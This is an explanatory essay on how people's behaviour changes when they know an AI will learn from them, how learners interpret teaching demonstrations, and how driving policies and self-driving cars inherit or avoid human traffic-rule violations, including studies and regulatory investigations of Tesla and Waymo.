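The algorithm's decision counted as much toward the pair's earnings as one of the dictator's own choices, drawn at random. All 161 dictators knew that they were training the algorithm, but its decisions had different consequences in each of five groups. The table shows how often dictators chose the option that was better for them when the other option was better for the receiver:

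| Consequences of the algorithm's decisions | Selfish choices |
|---|---|
| They affected only the current pair | 66% |
| They also affected a future pair | 68% |
| They also affected a future pair, and the current dictator received an extra payment based on the future dictator's earnings | 73% |
| As above, but with a 50% chance that the extra payment depended on the future receiver's earnings instead | 48% |
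| They affected only the current pair, with a 50% chance that the two players' payoffs from the algorithm would be swapped | 58% |

Knowing that the algorithm would affect strangers made no detectable difference. Dictators became much less selfish when the algorithm affected a future pair and they themselves might later receive a payment based on the weaker position. Selfishness fell less, from 66% to 58%, when only the current pair's payoffs could be swapped, and that drop was not statistically significant.

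Self-interest explains part of the large drop, since a dictator who may later depend on a receiver's earnings has a reason to be kinder to receivers. Klockmann and colleagues calculated that this would lead a purely selfish person to put 10% of the total weight on the receiver's payoff. Compared with the group that had no chance of a swap, the estimated weight rose by 29 percentage points when the dictator was behind, well above what incentives predict, and by 16 when the dictator was ahead, which is only slightly above the prediction. Klockmann and colleagues compare the result to John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that people choose fairer arrangements when they don't know which position they will occupy.

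The second row of the table seems to conflict with Treiman and colleagues' finding that people will give up money to train an AI that only others will face. But Treiman and colleagues compared trainers with people who heard nothing about training, while all of Klockmann and colleagues' dictators knew about it. If that knowledge alone made the dictators fairer, comparing them with one another would not show the effect. The stakes also differed, since refusing an unfair offer cost at most 15 cents, whereas the students in Frankfurt earned 13 euros on average.

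AI systems often learn from many people. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) varied how much each participant's choices affected what an algorithm learned. When responsibility was spread across many people, participants made more selfish choices, and so did the resulting algorithms. Changes in incentives or in the effects on others did not explain this. People who contribute only a tiny part of the training data may therefore feel little pressure to set a good example.

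### Choosing training data for profit

Training can also give people a convenient way to cheat. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues showed participants ten die rolls and paid them 1 cent for every point they reported. Reporting the rolls honestly earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

Some of the 597 participants in the first study reported the rolls themselves, and the rest instructed a simple program to do it. One group wrote rules for what to report after each number. Another group chose one of three sets of training data, in which the reports matched the rolls, sometimes exceeded them, or were always six. A third group set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

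| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Writing rules for a program | about 75% |
| Choosing training data for a program | about 50% |
| Setting a goal for a program | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to use the program. About half used it, and their honesty followed nearly the same pattern.

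Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. To cheat by writing rules, a person has to state that the program should report a 6 after a 1. Choosing dishonest training data or turning a dial toward profit gets a similar result without putting the lie into words.

The participants selected ready-made data instead of producing their own. People might find it harder to teach a program to lie if they had to tell ten lies themselves. The 95% figure may also overstate how honest people are in private, because the die rolls appeared on a computer screen. Köbis and colleagues note that people tend to report more honestly in this version of the task than when they roll a real die.

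### When training makes people fairer

The results differ partly because the trainers stood to gain from teaching the AI different things. In the first ultimatum experiments, an AI that made fairer offers would help responders like the participants. In the die task, a dishonest program earned money for its trainer. In the dictator game, a fairer algorithm became attractive to dictators who might end up depending on a receiver's earnings.

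Responsibility seems to matter as well. Refusing an offer openly shows disapproval. Choosing a dataset, by contrast, lets a person leave the dishonesty to a machine, and contributing to a large pool of data makes any one person's influence hard to see. But these explanations come from comparing different games. None of these experiments varied both the trainer's gain and responsibility within one game.

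The ten drivers at the stop sign might then drive differently depending on which cars their recordings would train. They might demonstrate rolling stops to save time on future trips if they were training their own cars, but stop fully if they were training every car that would pass their children's school.

### Bias or better evidence of the norm?

Treiman and colleagues treat it as a problem for developers that people behave differently when training an AI than they normally would. This is clearly a bias if the AI is supposed to predict a person's choices or act on that person's behalf. Maya, for example, didn't want to give up $2 to avoid being behind.

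A norm is about what people should do, though, so behavior meant as an example could be better evidence of it than ordinary behavior. Someone who turns down $3 in order to train an AI for strangers gives up a little money for a standard of fairness. The trainers' refusals suggest what they themselves want from the AI, whereas the ratings that Krupka and Weber collected reflect what raters expected others to say.

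The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, told WashU that the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that people could "just be taking the easy way out." Participants in the 2023 experiments also didn't know how the AI would learn. Some may have expected it to imitate them, and others may have expected it to look for the lowest offer they would accept.

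People can also exaggerate when they set an example. If responders think $4 is acceptable but refuse it to push the AI toward $5, their behavior overstates the norm. Some trainers also want to teach something that most people would reject. Treiman and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Users deliberately taught it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

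Staged behavior is therefore most useful as evidence of a norm when the trainers can't profit from teaching the wrong lesson. Experimenters can arrange this by making it possible for trainers to end up in the weaker position, as in the Frankfurt experiment. Analysts could also compare the trainers' refusals with independent ratings like Krupka and Weber's. If trainers refuse offers that most raters consider appropriate, they are probably exaggerating.

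### Demonstrators who deliberately teach

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a demonstrator is simply doing the task. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot both try to maximize the person's reward but only the person knows what it is. The person may then do better by giving an informative demonstration than by doing the task as efficiently as possible.

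A simple model of teaching makes a demonstration d more probable if it would lead a learner to the right conclusion. If θ is the rule the teacher wants to convey, then

$$P_{\text{teach}}(d\mid\theta) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(\theta\mid d)^{k}$$

The learner's probability on the right assumes ordinary behavior, and k measures how hard the teacher tries to be clear.

Suppose drivers who believe in stopping at an empty intersection stop 73% of the time, and drivers who don't believe in it stop 27% of the time. A learner that starts with even odds and sees a full stop gives the rule a probability of 73%. Each demonstration is more informative when the driver is teaching. With k = 3, a teacher who believes in the rule stops 95% of the time, because 0.73³ is about 20 times 0.27³.

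Contaminated demonstrations can do more harm if the learner wrongly assumes that people are teaching. If the learner knows that a driver is just driving, one rolling stop divides the odds that the rule exists by 2.7. If it wrongly assumes that the driver is teaching, the same rolling stop divides those odds by 20. An ordinary driver who believes in the rule still rolls 27% of the time, and the learner would take each of those lapses as a deliberate lesson that the rule doesn't exist.

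The opposite mistake is milder in this example. A learner that treats a teacher as an ordinary driver draws the right conclusion, but it needs to see three full stops to become as confident as it should have been after one. Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan compared the two mistakes in 2019 and also found that wrongly assuming a person is teaching is the worse one.

However, taking teachers literally when they exaggerate can also mislead, as it did with Maya. Correcting for exaggeration when there is none causes the reverse error. Suppose Leo refuses $3 and accepts $4 because his α is 1.5. An analyst who assumes that he, like Maya, values each lesson at 2 would place his α between 0.25 and 1 and underestimate how much he minds being behind.

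### Correcting for the training context

The most direct correction is to give the same choices to a randomly selected comparison group that doesn't know about the training. Suppose 60% of this group accept $3, compared with 45% of those who know. Under the noisy-choice formula with β = 1, the log-odds of acceptance equal the value of accepting minus the value of refusing. For the comparison group, this gives

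$$3 - 4\alpha = \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} \approx 0.41$$

so α is about 0.65. Applying the same formula to the informed group would give 0.80. If both groups have the same α, the difference comes from the value of teaching, T, which is about 0.61.

Because the shift can persist, the comparison group should be people who haven't trained an AI before. The method also estimates only an average, but some people may teach while others ignore the training, so an analyst might need a mixture model with a separate type for teachers.

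Organizations outside the laboratory may not be able to keep people uninformed, since privacy rules increasingly require them to disclose AI training and ask for consent. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) tested how such disclosures affect the way people play the ultimatum game. Most participants agreed to the training but chose not to read the details. They behaved much like people who didn't know about the training, while those who read the details refused unfair offers more often. In a second experiment, detailed disclosures had about the same effect as brief ones.

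A record of who agreed to training therefore isn't enough to correct the data. A record of who read the details would help, but people chose whether to read them, and those who did may have already cared more about fairness. Randomly assigning some people to read the details would separate the effect of reading from that prior difference.

Experimenters could also vary the total amount of money. Maya's lowest acceptable offer while training is $3.50 out of $10, the same as for someone with an α of 1.17 and no interest in teaching. If the total doubles to $20, Maya's limit rises to $6 and the other person's to $7, so Maya would accept an offer of $6.50 and the other person would reject it. This works only if the value of teaching doesn't change with the total, and people may care more about the lesson when more money is involved.

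Some people may respond to AI training by supplying less data or none. In *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) study contributors to the photography website Unsplash. They point out that creators can restrict access to existing work, change what they make, or stop making new work. A correction based only on people who still contribute would miss those who left because of the training.

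## Traffic violations in driving data, trained driving policies and deployed cars

People in traffic recordings usually don't know that an AI will learn from them, so they drive as they normally would, violations included. Governments also publish the rules of the road, which gives researchers a standard they lack for most social norms. But a program can check a recording against a written rule only after someone has defined the rule in measurable terms.

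### Measuring speed and following distance

Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022) did this for two rules in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, using the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The dataset contains 103,354 traffic recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo, each 20 seconds long, from six US cities.

For following distance, they used the three-second rule, a recommended practice in the United States. If another vehicle is within the distance that a car will cover in the next three seconds, the car's score is

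$$RC_{\text{distance}} = \frac{\text{gap}}{3\text{ s} \times \text{speed}}$$

Otherwise its score is 1. A car moving at 15 meters per second covers 45 meters in three seconds, so a gap of 30 meters gives it a score of 0.67. The score for speed is

$$RC_{\text{speed}} = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{speed limit}}{\text{speed}}\right)$$

Bogdoll and colleagues scored vehicles once per second and averaged each driver's scores within a recording:

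| Rule | Average score | Drivers who fully complied | Drivers who scored at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-second gap | 0.867 | over 50% | almost 80% |
| Speed limit | 0.967 | over 60% | nearly all |

Nearly half of the drivers followed too closely at some point, and up to 40% exceeded the speed limit. Severe violations were rare. Bogdoll and colleagues describe a speed score of 0.75 as 25% over the limit, but by their formula it is 33% over.

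These shares depend on choices that the rules don't specify. A car two seconds behind another scores 0.67 and counts as a violator, yet it satisfies the two-second rule that many driving guides recommend. For the speed test, Bogdoll and colleagues left out cars traveling below 80% of the limit, to exclude parked and congested traffic. Including those cars would lower the share of speeders, because all of them were obeying the limit.

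### Errors and justified exceptions

A more recent count comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that tests driving policies on scenes from recorded drives. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, applied its tests to the human drivers in 103,288 training scenes:

| Test | Scenes in which the human scored zero | Share of scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Staying near the center of the lane | 9,982 | 9.7% |
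| Obeying traffic lights | 2,156 | 2.1% |
| Staying out of oncoming lanes | 876 | 0.8% |
| Avoiding an imminent collision | 18 | 0.02% |
| Avoiding an at-fault collision | 10 | 0.01% |

The human failed at least one test in 12.2% of scenes. This isn't the violation rate of ordinary traffic, because NAVSIM's developers chose challenging scenes and removed many in which the human scored badly on an earlier set of tests. Those tests covered collisions but not lane keeping or traffic lights, which partly explains why collisions are so rare in the table.

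Many of the failures may not be violations. A driver fails the lane-keeping test by staying more than half a meter from the center of the route for 20 consecutive steps outside intersections. Someone who moves over to pass a cyclist fails it just like someone who drifts while looking at a phone.

Measurement errors also produce apparent violations. Bogdoll and colleagues found that some following-distance scores near zero came from the dataset's perception errors, mostly overlapping detections of vehicles. In NAVSIM, Guo and colleagues compared each human's path with 16,384 alternatives. In 1,057 of the 2,156 scenes where the human failed the traffic-light test, every alternative failed too. A driver who could still have stopped would normally have had at least one legal alternative, so the car may already have been in the intersection when the light turned red, or the recorded state of the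 light may have been wrong.

Recordings can sometimes show that a violation was justified. Crossing the center line is probably reasonable if a parked van blocks the lane, and a driver isn't to blame for a short gap if another car has just cut in. Other reasons don't show up in the recording. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a study of how to express the UK Highway Code in logic for automated vehicles, gives the example of a driver who escapes a speeding penalty by explaining that there was a medical emergency, but a camera would record only the speed.

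### When the human broke the rule too

The second version of the NAVSIM benchmark handles exceptions by excusing any failure that the human driver shares. If the human scored zero on a test, the policy gets full marks for it. Otherwise, the policy keeps its own score. The benchmark then multiplies four of the scores, for collisions, staying on the road, driving direction and traffic lights, by a weighted average of five others, including progress and lane keeping.

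*DriveFuture* (2026) explains that this filter reduces false penalties from annotation errors and necessary maneuvers. Papers on driving policies, including *PlanWAM* (2026) and *CodeWAM* (2026), still use the filter.

The filter also removes the penalty for real violations. If the human driver ran a red light, a policy that runs it in the same scene without coming near another car gets the same full score for obeying the light as a policy that stops. The policy that runs the light also makes more progress, so it can score higher overall. NAVSIM's developers warned that the filter could hide important failures.

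Guo and colleagues found that the same rule had entered training data. A driving policy called GTRS-Dense learns to score the 16,384 alternative paths and picks one. Its training labels come from NAVSIM's tests, and when the human failed a test, the label generator marked every path as passing it. In the typical scene where the human failed lane keeping, this changed 14,391 paths from fail to pass. The policy therefore learned that almost any position on the road was acceptable there, including those unrelated to the human's maneuver.

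In a typical new scene where the human stayed in lane, the trained policy scored a path that passed the lane-keeping test above one that failed it 98% of the time, compared with 71% where the human didn't stay in lane. Some of this gap could arise because the latter scenes are harder, so Guo and colleagues trained the policy a little further, once with the excused labels and once with the original ones. Training with the original labels improved lane keeping by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points in scenes where the filter applied, but made the policy's plans less consistent from one moment to the next. Neither set of labels led to a clearly better overall benchmark score, which was computed without the filter.

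If a human driver's failure on a test means that the test can't be used to judge the scene, the developer could leave that test out of the training loss for that scene instead of marking every path as passing. The policy would then learn nothing about the rule from that scene, rather than learning that any path is acceptable.

### Penalties for crashing and leaving the road

Developers can also add rules to imitation learning. *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues, 2021) trained a policy to plan paths like those of one person recorded driving on a 29-kilometer road. The training loss included a steep penalty for paths that left the lane or reached the car ahead. In simulation, ordinary behavior cloning drifted out of the lane within seconds, while the policy trained with the penalty stayed in it. That policy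 still broke the safety limits in some of the harder test scenarios.

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop*, combined imitation with reinforcement learning in a method called Reinforcing Traffic Rules (RTR). It trains simulated drivers to stay as close as possible to human driving while avoiding infractions. In simplified form, the training loss is

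$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{infractions}}$$

The first part measures how far the simulated drivers end up from where the human drivers were. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes each infraction. The simulated drivers are trained in the simulator, so their training includes the consequences of their own mistakes. It also includes invented emergencies, such as sudden cut-ins, for which no human demonstrations exist.

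| Training | Collisions, ordinary traffic | Distance from human's position after 5 seconds | Collisions, invented emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.89% | 4.50 m | 12.13% |
| RTR | 0.38% | 5.16 m | 3.61% |

RTR (Reinforcing Traffic Rules) prevented most of the collisions in emergencies and made the driving only slightly less humanlike. But the only violations it penalized were collisions and driving off the road, which human drivers also try to avoid. A penalty for speeding would often conflict with the demonstrations, since many of the drivers in Waymo's recordings exceeded the limit. Zhang and colleagues' results don't show how much less humanlike a policy would become with such a penalty.

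### Giving more weight to stopping

Some policies run red lights because stopping is rare in their training data. In *RedLight-VLA*, Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found that hard braking occurs in only about 1.5% of their recorded frames and pulling away from a standstill in about 2.8%. Most frames show steady driving, so a policy can have a low average error even if it brakes badly.

Their method gives a larger weight in the training loss to rare moments when the recorded driver brakes hard, slows by more than 30%, pulls away from a stop or accelerates sharply. If hard braking had a weight of 10 and everything else a weight of 1, hard braking's share of the total weight would rise from 1.5% to about 13%. The method then rescales the weights so that they average 1, which keeps the overall size of the loss unchanged.

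Sudhakar and colleagues also trained the policy to report the state of the traffic light and the position of the stop line. The answers came from the car's existing perception software, so nobody had to label them by hand. The table shows the results on recorded drives:

| Training | Crossed the line at red | Stopped wrongly at green | Speed error at the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 7.3% | 3.2% | 0.816 m/s |
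| With light and stop-line reports | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.773 m/s |
| With reports and new weights | 6.8% | 3.9% | 0.712 m/s |

The improvement at red lights was small, and the policy stopped wrongly at green more often. Using the reports alone reduced red-light crossings as much as the full method did, so the new weights may not have contributed to the reduction. Sudhakar and colleagues didn't measure rule compliance with the new weights alone and give no estimate of how much the figures would vary between training runs.

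This weighting addresses rare behavior rather than demonstrations that contain violations. Slowing from 50 km/h to 8 km/h gets the same extra weight whether or not the driver stops completely, so a rolling stop can count as much as a full one. Speeding up to beat a light can also get extra weight. The red-light measure has a similar limitation to NAVSIM's filter, because it counts a crossing only when the human driver stayed behind the line.

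### Training with the UK Highway Code

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues used written rules more directly in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (November 2026). They first fine-tuned a small vision-language model to copy a demonstrator's throttle and steering. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, using a program that checks compliance with three parts of the Highway Code: adapting speed to conditions, keeping a safe distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists.

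For each scene, the policy proposes four actions. The program predicts where each would take the car a moment later and checks which rules it would satisfy. The reward for an action a is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r} s_r + 0.05\,\frac{n_{\text{pass}}}{n} - \lVert a - a^* \rVert^2$$

Here n is the number of rules that apply, s is 1 for each rule the action satisfies and −1 for each it breaks, and a* is the demonstrator's action. In the most successful version, training makes an action more probable if its reward is above the average of the four and less probable if it is below.

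Under this formula, if only one rule applies, obeying it instead of breaking it adds 2.05 to the reward. Changing the throttle from fully open to closed lowers the reward by at most 1, so the rule outweighs the demonstration. If all three rules apply, obeying one more of them adds only about 0.68, which may not be enough to outweigh the demonstration.

| Situation | Compliance after imitation | Compliance after the best rule-guided training |
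|---|---|---|
| Speed on icy roads | 43.6% | 100% |
| Giving way to pedestrians and children | 0% | 100% |
| Following distance | 75–87%, depending on the situation | About 2–4 percentage points higher |
| All rule checks | 92.9% | 97.6% |

Dagda and colleagues conclude from the icy-road result that the demonstrations did not always follow the rules. This is plausible, but the demonstrator was a program in the driving simulator CARLA that followed a route, controlled its speed, and reacted to red lights and obstacles. Any violations therefore came from its programming, not from haste or self-interest.

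Some of the early failures probably also came from poor copying of the demonstrator. After imitation alone, the policy's throttle differed from the demonstrator's by 47 percentage points on average. Rule-guided training improved compliance and also brought the policy closer to the demonstrator, reducing this difference to 19 points. If the demonstrator's violations had been the main problem, better compliance should have moved the policy away from the demonstrator's behavior.

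The separate contribution of each rule is also unclear. When Dagda and colleagues left the giving-way rule out of the reward, violations of that rule rose from 0% to 6.1%. But violations of the giving-way rule also rose, to 5.4% or 4.4%, when they kept that rule and left out one of the other two.

The same checking program supplied both the training reward and the test results, so the 100% figures mean that the policy learned to satisfy that program. A separate vision model labeled which roads were icy, but the researchers describe collecting data only in clear and rainy weather, so some of the "icy" roads may have been wet. The test scored planned actions on recorded images and didn't let the policy drive. The results still show that explicit feedback can greatly improve compliance when a developer knows the rule and can write a test for it.

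### A rolling stop that engineers wrote

In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States because a test version of its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Most drivers roll through empty stop signs, and Tesla had programmed FSD to do the same, but only if it detected no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

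Those conditions are clear evidence that engineers deliberately chose when a violation was acceptable and wrote the exception into the software. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries related to the feature, and disabled it with a software update.

In later versions of FSD, Tesla replaced most of the hand-written driving code with a neural network trained to imitate human driving in video from customers' cars. In Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff says the company used only recordings in which people had handled a situation well. Staff graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver" would do.

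This is filtering by human judgment, so rolling stops can get through if the graders see nothing wrong with them. During a livestreamed drive in August 2023, Musk said that people rarely stop completely at stop signs, so Tesla had to look for recordings of those who did. Tesla already knew the rule from the law and from its dealings with regulators, and used it to select the demonstrations rather than learning it from them.

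### Red lights under Full Self-Driving

In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of traffic violations by cars using FSD. NHTSA listed 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, and estimated that 2.88 million cars had the system. Some cars drove through red lights, and others drove in the wrong direction.

Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025) reports that in six of the crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection on red and hit another vehicle. Some owners complained that FSD had misread traffic lights, and others that it had failed to stop completely. Misreading a light is a perception fault, whereas recognizing a red light and driving on anyway would point to a fault in the driving policy, possibly one learned through imitation. In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked both how well FSD detects signals, signs and lane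 markings and how it responds to them.

The public evidence isn't yet enough to identify one cause. Wrong-way driving is hard to attribute to copying, because few people do it on purpose. Copying is a more plausible explanation for incomplete stops, which are common among human drivers. To tell the explanations apart, investigators would need the car's record of what it detected before each violation.

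Even counting the violations is difficult. 32CARS's *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla’s FSD after 80 traffic-law violations* reports a later total of at least 80. Tesla asked NHTSA for more time in January 2026, saying that keyword searches had returned many unrelated records and that staff still had to review 8,313 by hand. In April 2026, Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* reported that the agency and Tesla had met several times about the violations.

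News reports sometimes confuse this case with NHTSA's investigation of FSD in fog, glare and other poor visibility, which the agency upgraded in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a stage that often precedes a recall. Electrek counts nine incidents in that investigation, one of them fatal. The investigation concerns perception, specifically whether FSD detects that its view has deteriorated and warns the driver in time.

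In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, Lambert (2026) reports that Tesla's data confirm driver assistance was active during the fatal crash in New Jersey, but it isn't clear whether this was FSD or basic Autopilot. FSD is supposed to stop at stop signs, while basic Autopilot isn't designed to. If Autopilot was on, the missing feature would be enough to explain the violation, without imitation or a misread sign.

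### School buses and school zones

In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo robotaxi driving around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. The car stopped at first, then continued. Waymo said the bus was partly blocking the driveway the car was leaving, and the car couldn't see the bus's flashing lights or stop sign from there.

The Austin school district then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles, and the district reported further cases after Waymo had updated the software. Waymo's explanation of the Atlanta case suggests a perception fault. The repeated cases in Austin also suggest a problem with how the software decided that it could proceed. People illegally pass school buses too, so the software could have learned this by imitation, but nothing in Waymo's explanation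 suggests imitation or a deliberate setting.

In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the posted limit when school-zone restrictions are active. The petition includes three links to videos, and opening a review doesn't mean that NHTSA endorses the claims. If the claims are true, the cars might have missed the signs, used the wrong limit, or learned from drivers who ignore the limit. Comparing the speed limit stored by the software with the car's actual speed would help distinguish these explanations.

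### The written rule or the usual practice

Bogdoll and colleagues argue that automated cars need some of people's flexibility with traffic rules, because a car that doesn't allow for common deviations can disturb traffic. In an early example, reported by the *New York Times* in 2015, a Google test car got stuck at a four-way stop because it waited for other drivers to stop completely, and they kept inching forward.

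Unexpected caution can also be dangerous. RedLight-VLA's extra stops at green lights could cause rear-end collisions, although the test on recorded drives didn't measure this. In 1964, David Solomon found that US drivers on rural highways crashed more often when they drove much slower or much faster than the surrounding traffic. But many of the slow vehicles were probably turning, and a later study that left out turning vehicles found a much weaker effect.

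The evidence that higher speeds are dangerous is stronger. In a widely used model by the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson, the number of fatal crashes is proportional to the fourth power of average speed. If everyone drives 10% faster, the model predicts about 46% more fatal crashes, because 1.1⁴ is about 1.46. A self-driving fleet that copied the usual amount of speeding would preserve this risk, even if it fitted in well with other traffic.

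Supporters of following the law can also point to Waymo, whose cars generally obey traffic rules. A 2025 study by Waymo researchers found that over 56.7 million driverless miles, the cars had 96% fewer injury-causing collisions with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers. But Waymo's cars also look in every direction at once and never get tired or drunk, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of obeying the law. Tesla's safety claims are harder to use as evidence. In a June letter citing a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) called the analysis behind them weak and misleading.

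Responsibility is another reason to be cautious about copying human violations. *Mind the Gaps* points out that a person can weigh a possible fine or accident against the time saved, and is then responsible for the decision. An automated vehicle may have no driver who can be held responsible. FSD is a partial exception because a person must supervise it and, according to NHTSA's description (reproduced by the Center for Auto Safety), remains responsible for obeying traffic laws. But the supervisor didn't decide to teach the car to make rolling stops, and the same software may make them in millions of cars.

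Many traffic laws let drivers cross a center line to pass an obstruction, such as a parked van, when the way is clear, and a developer can program that exception with its conditions. A rolling stop at an empty intersection is different because the law requires the driver to stop and the driver could easily do so. Tesla's 2022 rolling-stop feature had explicit conditions, so regulators could examine the exception and object to it. If a neural network learns the same habit from thousands of recordings, regulators may not discover it until they see the cars roll through intersections.
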